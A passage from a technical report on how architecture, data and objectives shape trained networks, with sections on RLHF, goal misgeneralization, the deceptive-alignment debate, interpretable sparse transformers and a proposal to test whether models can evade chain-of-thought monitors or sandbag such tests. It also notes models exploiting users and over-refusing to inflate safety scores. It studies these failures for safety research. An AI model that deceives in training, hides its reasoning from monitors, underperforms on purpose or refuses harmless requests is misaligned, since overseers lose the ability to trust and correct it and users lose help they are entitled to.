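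Architecture also mattered more when the practice tasks were less representative. After meta-training on 12 ancient alphabets instead of all 30, the convolutional network's accuracy on characters fell from 94.9% to 89.8%, and the transformer's from 89.6% to 55.4%. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the starting weights, because meta-learning chose the learning rates too.

### Why pretraining may do the same

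Post-training starts from pretrained weights, so pretraining could reduce the differences between architectures in much the same way. Text contains many kinds of task, so a network that has learned to predict it has features that later training can reuse. If a transformer and a Mamba model learned similar features from the same text, a small set of new examples might lead both to the same solution.

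This is an inference from the meta-learning results, and the analogy is imperfect because pretraining rewards good predictions, while meta-learning directly rewards fast learning on the next task. If the analogy holds, pretrained architectures should differ most on tasks unlike anything in their training text. Researchers could test this by pretraining two architectures on the same text, then fine-tuning both on examples that fit two different rules. They could then compare which rule each network follows with which rule the same architecture follows when trained from random weights.

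### Where fine-tuning changes a network

The importance of architecture can differ even between two features of the same training run. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) measured how much the activations in different layers changed during 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 pretrained models, including transformers, Mamba and a recurrent network called RWKV. In 189 of 190 runs with standard training, activations changed more in layers closer to the output.

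The steepness of its growth depended on the objective. Billa estimated how far each objective was from the pretraining one by comparing their gradients at the last layer before fine-tuning began. In eight of nine models, more distant objectives tended to produce a steeper rise.

How widely the change spread across layers depended mostly on the model. On average, the final layer accounted for 41% of the measured change in BERT-base, 47% in Pythia, 98% in GPT-2 and 100% in OPT. The objective also had some effect, especially in Pythia, where the final layer's share had a standard deviation of 34 percentage points across objectives.

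These models differ in their pretraining as well as their architecture, and Billa notes that a causal claim would require changing only the architecture. The results also depend on model size. When Billa forced every layer's weights to change by the same proportion, the rise toward the output vanished in Pythia with 160 million parameters but not in OPT with 125 million. Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters and OPT with 1.3 billion both showed a rise, and Pythia's was steeper. None of the runs used instruction tuning or RLHF.

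### When many losses give similar results

When several losses produce nearly the same model, architecture isn't necessarily responsible. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by comparing eight losses that train a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, including the direct preference optimization that SecAlign uses. Every loss had the same training stages and a similar search for good settings.

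On a summarization task, the eight models won between 87.2% and 92.6% of comparisons with reference summaries. Tuning a single constant raised one loss's win rate by 43.4 points, far more than the 5.4-point spread between the models. The experiment did not vary architecture as a factor, so it can't be used to estimate architecture's effect. The similar results could equally come from the shared data, the pretrained weights or the tuning.

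The losses also differed on a harder task. Four of them are pairwise and depend only on the gap between the two answers' scores. The other four are pointwise and push the preferred answer's score up and the rejected one's down separately. If the scores rise from 2 and 1 to 5 and 4, a simple pairwise loss stays at 0.31, while a simple pointwise loss rises from 1.44 to 4.02. Llama 3.1 8B won 19.0% to 21.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a test of difficult requests, when trained with the pairwise losses, and 13.5% to 17.3% when trained with the pointwise losses. If the type of loss made no difference, the four pairwise losses would take the top four places once in 70 times.

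Even these eight losses cover a narrow range, because they all favor the preferred answer. Swapping the labels "preferred" and "rejected" would train the opposite behavior. One could describe that swap as a change to the data or as a reversed sign in the loss. In RLHF, data and objective are even harder to separate, because the reward comes from a model trained on human comparisons.

### Whether the causes can be ranked

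Analysis of variance is a standard statistical method that divides the variation in results among the factors an experimenter changed. For the dense and convolutional linear networks from the start of this report, that division is different for each choice of losses.

| Losses in the experiment | Share due to architecture | Share due to loss | Share due to their combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential and logistic | 100% | 0% | 0% |
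| Exponential, with and without the L2 penalty | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| The L2 and Fourier L1 penalties | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Every row uses the same networks and training data, so the percentages depend on which losses the experimenter chose as much as on the networks. The share in the last column can't be assigned to the network or the loss alone, because the effect of changing the loss depends on which network it trains.

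The larger studies also covered different ranges, and none varied all four factors widely.

| Study | Architecture | Data | Initial weights | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | Llama, GPT, Mamba | Several text collections | Random seeds | Next-token prediction only |
| Bencomo and colleagues | Four types | Three kinds of task | Random or meta-learned | Same for each task |
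| Billa | Four families | Wikipedia only | Each model's own pretraining | Four or five per model |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Transformers only | Preference pairs | Each model's own pretraining | Eight losses |

Data may look dominant partly because researchers can choose from very different collections of text but compare only architectures that already work well. Architecture would appear to matter more in a study that included designs with obvious defects, and data would appear to matter more in one that included random text.

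Whether architecture matters more than data, initial weights or the objective can be answered only for a specific set of options. For example, a developer choosing between two architectures and three datasets can measure whether changing the architecture or the dataset affects a given property of the trained network more. The result may help with that decision, but it isn't a general fact about neural networks.

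Hard limits are the exception, because they hold whatever loss, dataset and starting weights an experimenter chooses.

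## What the cases imply for RLHF, reward shaping and design by architecture

By the time developers apply RLHF, they have already chosen the architecture and pretrained the weights. They can still change the objective and the data, which can alter behavior a great deal. In 2022, OpenAI used example answers and RLHF to turn GPT-3, which mostly continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which followed requests, without changing the architecture. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters.

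### What training alone can change

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods that reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models. The failures included deception, prompt injection, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training). Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

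The agents tried to close the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score on several benchmarks at once. Their overall score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap they closed on each benchmark, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. For example, a method that closes 81% of the gap on one of two benchmarks and 1% on the other scores 9%, although the ordinary average is 41%.

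For deception, the best method closed 82% of the gap in Google's Gemma 2 2B. The model could answer a neutral question correctly but then repeat a falsehood when a user pressed it or planted the falsehood in the text. The agent wrote pairs of training examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true. The model had to correct the false statement and continue from the true one, so it could not succeed by contradicting everything.

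For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the objective or the data mattered more for sycophancy in a two-billion-parameter Qwen model. They restricted what the agents could change and let them search again.

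| What the agents could use | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, self-made data allowed | 4.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, public data only | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning plus a KL term, self-made data allowed | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

The KL term pulls the model's predictions toward those of a frozen copy of itself. Adding it helped far more than any choice of data did under plain fine-tuning. Switching among the eight preference losses made less difference, probably because they all did nearly the same job. But the evidence for the KL term's effect is limited to one failure in one model, with one search per row, and the architecture never changed.

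Training improves performance on what is measured, but sometimes on little else. When the agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, they closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two others, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap and made the score worse (−11.9%), respectively. A model can also easily raise its safety score by refusing more requests. In a run that targeted ten failures together on a 32-billion-parameter model, the version with the highest combined safety score, 48.0, refused too many harmless requests. The best version without that problem scored 21.6.

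### A bias that preference training barely moved

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, looked at a property that ordinary preference training doesn't target. They gave Llama 3 8B tweets in African American English and in Standard American English, and measured how likely the model was to describe each writer with various traits. The score for a trait is the average of

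log [ p(trait | African American English) / p(trait | Standard American English) ].

If the model gives "intelligent" a probability of 1% after the first text and 2% after the second, the score is −0.69. An unbiased model would score zero for every trait, but Llama 3 linked very favorable and very unfavorable traits to African American English, and neutral traits to Standard American English.

Three preference-training methods, including direct preference optimization, largely preserved this pattern. After direct preference optimization, the average score rose by 0.175, but the standard deviation of the change was only 0.031. Most traits therefore shifted by similar amounts, so the differences between them remained. Prompts that openly named racial groups produced larger and less even changes in the scores, although that test was noisier.

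The preference data concerned general helpfulness and harmlessness, so the loss hardly depended on the dialect bias. Attention sinks may survive instruction tuning for the same reason. The dialect result therefore doesn't show the architecture resisting the objective. Barnhart and colleagues also trained only adapters, and both of their base models were transformers pretrained on large amounts of text. A fairer test of the objective would use preference pairs that penalize the dialect bias directly.

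### Why a correct reward can leave the goal open

Even a reward that scores exactly the right thing may not determine what an agent learns to pursue. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in a maze. If every door in training is red, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. The difference appears only when the agent meets a blue door.

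The paper is mainly about networks that themselves search through possible actions and compare how well each serves some goal. It calls the training criterion the "base objective" and the network's own goal the "mesa-objective". Making the two agree is the "inner alignment" problem.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this kind of failure in simple video games. In CoinRun, the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

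A shaped reward would not have fixed this. If the designers had added a small bonus for each step toward the coin, it would also have rewarded each step toward the right-hand end in every training level. Reward shaping can make a task easier to learn, but it can't separate two goals unless the added terms reward them differently somewhere in training.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behavior. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to reach coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over the last fifth of it. Counting collected coins can hide the problem, because an agent may run into one by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an ordinary agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%.

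One of the maze experiments comes closer to revealing an inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, though the training reward hadn't favored color over shape. The preference could come from the network, the training algorithm or the way the game draws its objects. All the agents in these games were feedforward networks trained with one algorithm, so the experiments can't separate these causes.

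### What a reward does to a network

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, objects to treating the reward as the agent's goal in the first place. His argument concerns policy gradient methods, the family that includes the algorithm in the CoinRun experiments. In the simplest version, the change in the weights after an action is

α · R · ∇ log p(action | situation),

where α is the learning rate and R is the reward that followed. The reward determines how strongly training reinforces the action. The network doesn't need to represent the reward, or to want it.

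Suppose a robot earns a reward whenever it puts trash in a bin. Training strengthens whatever computations led to the reward, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. If the robot later learns that a button delivers the reward, it has no particular reason to press it, because training never reinforced computations about reward. Turner therefore thinks developers should stop searching for an objective that would be safe to maximize and instead ask which computations their training strengthens.

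He argues that selecting agents that get a lot of reward doesn't especially favor those that want it, because training selects equally for everything that reliably accompanies the reward, including putting trash away. He allows that agents could value reward but expects it to be a weaker motive. He had not analyzed how starting from a pretrained language model, as RLHF does, would affect this argument.

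Architecture matters here because a reward can reinforce only computations that the network can perform. In Sokoban, the same reward could reinforce walking in circles in a DRC but not in a ResNet, which can't use the extra time to plan.

A similar interaction appears with model size in language models. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to satisfy simulated users. Half of the users gave high ratings to short-sighted advice, such as encouragement to take up smoking. Larger models exploited these users less in a therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm), but more as general-purpose assistants (+0.81) and when answering political questions (+0.72).

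The training algorithm and the model that simulated user ratings were the same in all three settings. In the therapy setting, safe answers could also earn high ratings, and the larger models found more of them. The models also differ in pretraining and earlier safety training, so size isn't a clean measure of architecture here. Still, a developer who tested only the therapy setting would have drawn the wrong conclusion about larger models.

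### When a network learns to search

Hubinger and colleagues expected architecture to affect whether a network becomes an optimizer. A lookup table that stores a separate answer for each input cannot be an optimizer. Memory and recurrence make a network more likely to become one, because they give it more time to finish a search.

They illustrate the trade-off with a simple formula. Training has a total amount of effort P to spend, and the task has N situations that each need a different strategy. If the network learns to do an amount x of its own searching, which costs f(x) to teach, the effort available for each situation is

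(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 situations, the best value of x is 5, and with 40 it is 20. Training on more varied tasks therefore favors search. If a more suitable architecture halves f(x) by making search easier to learn, the best values double to 10 and 40. The formula is very simplified, but it shows how the training task and the architecture could together produce a learned optimizer.

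### Whether training favors deception

The most worrying possibility in this line of work is deceptive alignment, in which a model has a goal its developers did not intend and behaves well in training because this helps it pursue that goal later. Its outputs in training can be the same as an honest model's. Both models then have the same loss, so which one training produces would depend on inductive bias.

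Evan Hubinger argued in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, that the bias may favor deception. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rejected a central part of this argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024).

1. An honest model has to have the intended goal. A deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all of them give it a reason to behave well during training. There are therefore more ways to be deceptive, and some of them involve very simple goals.
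2. On the other side, a deceptive model has to work out that good behavior serves its goal. This takes extra computation, so a bias toward fast solutions would favor honesty.
3. Belrose and Pope reply that the same kind of counting would predict that neural networks never generalize, because far more functions fit the training data and fail elsewhere than fit it and succeed. Networks do generalize, so the counting must be wrong.
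4. Defenders answer that the count should not treat all functions equally. It should give more weight to those that take up more of the space of possible weights, or that have shorter descriptions.

A small example shows how much the weighting matters. Suppose a rule gives yes-or-no answers to 20 questions, and training covers 10 of them. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to answer the other 10, and only one follows the rule throughout. If all are equally likely, the chance of learning the rule is about 0.1%. If each exception to the rule makes a set of answers 32 times less likely, the chance is 1/(1 + 1/32)¹⁰, or about 74%.

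Work on untrained networks suggests that the architecture supplies much of this weighting. The network that Teney and colleagues built without a bias toward simple functions failed to generalize, much as equal counting predicts. Belrose and Pope are therefore right about the networks people normally use, but the weighted version of the argument survives. Applying it would require estimating how much weight a particular architecture gives to honest and deceptive solutions, which nobody knows how to do for a large language model.

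A general preference for simplicity doesn't settle the question either, because the grammar with the best combined score changed when the training sentences in the grammar experiments became less varied. Depth matters to the argument about speed because a network with little room for unwritten computation may be unable to plan a complicated deception without writing some of it down. Extra loops or layers would relax that limit. But these experiments all concern grammar, images and puzzles, and none measured how often different architectures produce deceptive models.

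### Building a network that people can read

Inspecting a network's internal computation might distinguish an honest model from a deceptive one even if the loss can't. Ordinary transformers are difficult to inspect because they spread each concept over many neurons and use each neuron for several concepts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this problem by removing most of the connections.

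Researchers trained models on Python code with ordinary next-token prediction. After every update, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. Once training ends, such a model is equivalent to a network in which most connections don't exist.

The researchers then took 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, and pruned each model to the smallest circuit that could still do the task. Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a comparable pretraining loss. Because the objective was the same, this is good evidence that the structure caused the difference in circuit size.

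The circuit for closing a string has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies its type from the second.

Correctly predicting how a model will behave on new inputs is stronger evidence of understanding it than a plausible diagram. For example, the circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. It did, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

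Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The researchers also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models.

Training sparse models may still help people understand ordinary dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models to mirror a dense one, with learned translations between their internal activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of a sparse model's nonzero weights have an understandable role on their own, which is far less common in dense models.

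### What architecture can and can't do for safety

The hard limits in this report restrict what a model can compute but don't give it values. For example, a system can keep untrusted documents away from the model that plans its actions, but this doesn't determine which plans are good. Architecture can still affect dispositions. After the same training, models with ASIDE's rotation ignored planted instructions more often than models without it, although the rotation would not have had this effect without training.

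A second attraction of design by architecture is that developers can inspect an architecture before they pay for training. Inspection can reveal limits, such as a linear RNN's range of eigenvalues or the number of steps between readable tokens, but it is a poor guide to which solution a network will learn within those limits. For example, a U-Net's structure lets it use a whole image, yet some U-Nets learned to work locally. Current AI models also do poorly at predicting which of several architectures will train best.

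Architectural changes vary too much in their effects on performance and computation for a general rule. Weight sparsity requires prohibitively more computation. Doubling one term in DeltaNet adds none, and gated attention slightly improves prediction while removing most of the attention sink. Competition will probably not stop developers from adopting changes like the last two. A conflict between efficiency and visible reasoning is a more serious problem. Looped transformers might create one, since they could save computing power while making more of the reasoning invisible.

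Later training can undo some architectural safeguards but not others. It can't remove a hard limit while the architecture stays the same, although a model may find a way around the limit, as transformers do by writing out their steps. But training can override an architectural preference. For example, adding one large shape to the training images was enough to make a U-Net use information from outside its usual local area. Weight sparsity lasts only as long as developers keep resetting weights to zero, so ordinary fine-tuning could restore the missing connections.

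Safeguards that come from training have the same weakness. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### A proposal to disclose architectural risks

A week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked AI companies to make this part of their work more visible. It has three requests:

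- **Report the architecture's capacity for hidden reasoning.** The suggested measure is opaque serial depth. The reports would cover internal prototypes as well as released models, if they are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier.
- **Share evidence on monitorability.** Companies would publish what they know about how architecture and training affect it, and outside experts would check the results and run their own tests, perhaps every six months.
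- **Publish a policy.** It would define which architectures raise concern, what evidence would show that one is acceptable, and how the company weighs performance against monitorability.

As an alternative to depth, Redwood Research also suggests comparing a model's progress without a chain of thought to its overall progress. Suppose past models gained one point on tasks without a chain of thought for every two points of general ability. A new design that gained four points on the first measure and only two on the second would have improved at silent reasoning far more than usual.

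The outside tests would try to make a model evade its monitors. In one version, the model has an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and a monitor reads its chain of thought. Testers would start with a simple request to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, and finally fine-tune the model to hide what it is doing. Fine-tuning matters because a model might deliberately do badly on the test.

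Redwood Research accepts that companies would have to reveal some intellectual property, but argues that the public interest justifies it. The outside reviewers might not need to see the architecture, since they could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements. A company could also publish its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's depth.

Depth also has technical weaknesses as a measure. Copies of a model could exchange internal activations instead of text, which might hide a lot of communication while adding little depth. The proposal acknowledges this and asks companies to describe such channels separately. Depth also doesn't show when chains of thought get shorter and less informative, which was the main problem measured in Astra. The outside tests would be more likely to catch that, so the second request seems more valuable than the first.

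A harder problem is that the proposal relies on companies to cooperate. The companies with the most to report, those that have found a profitable but opaque architecture, would have the least reason to report it.

### Matching the lever to the property

The table gives the lever with the best evidence for five properties that developers may want.

| Property | Lever with the best evidence | Evidence | Main weakness |
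|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Objective and data | Chen and colleagues reduced compliance with jailbreaks in a small model | Models may refuse harmless requests too |
| Honesty | Objective and data | The same study closed 82% of the gap on deception benchmarks | Good scores don't reveal why a model is honest |
| Readable reasoning | Both | Limited depth forces long calculations into text, and Bakker and Anwar's objective made chains of thought more informative | Better pretraining lets models do more without writing |
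| Separating instructions from data | Both | Penman's marks inside the network, trained on planted instructions, kept models secure and useful | Attackers with access to the weights can still succeed |
| Internal legibility | Architecture | Gao and colleagues found circuits about 16 times smaller | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power |
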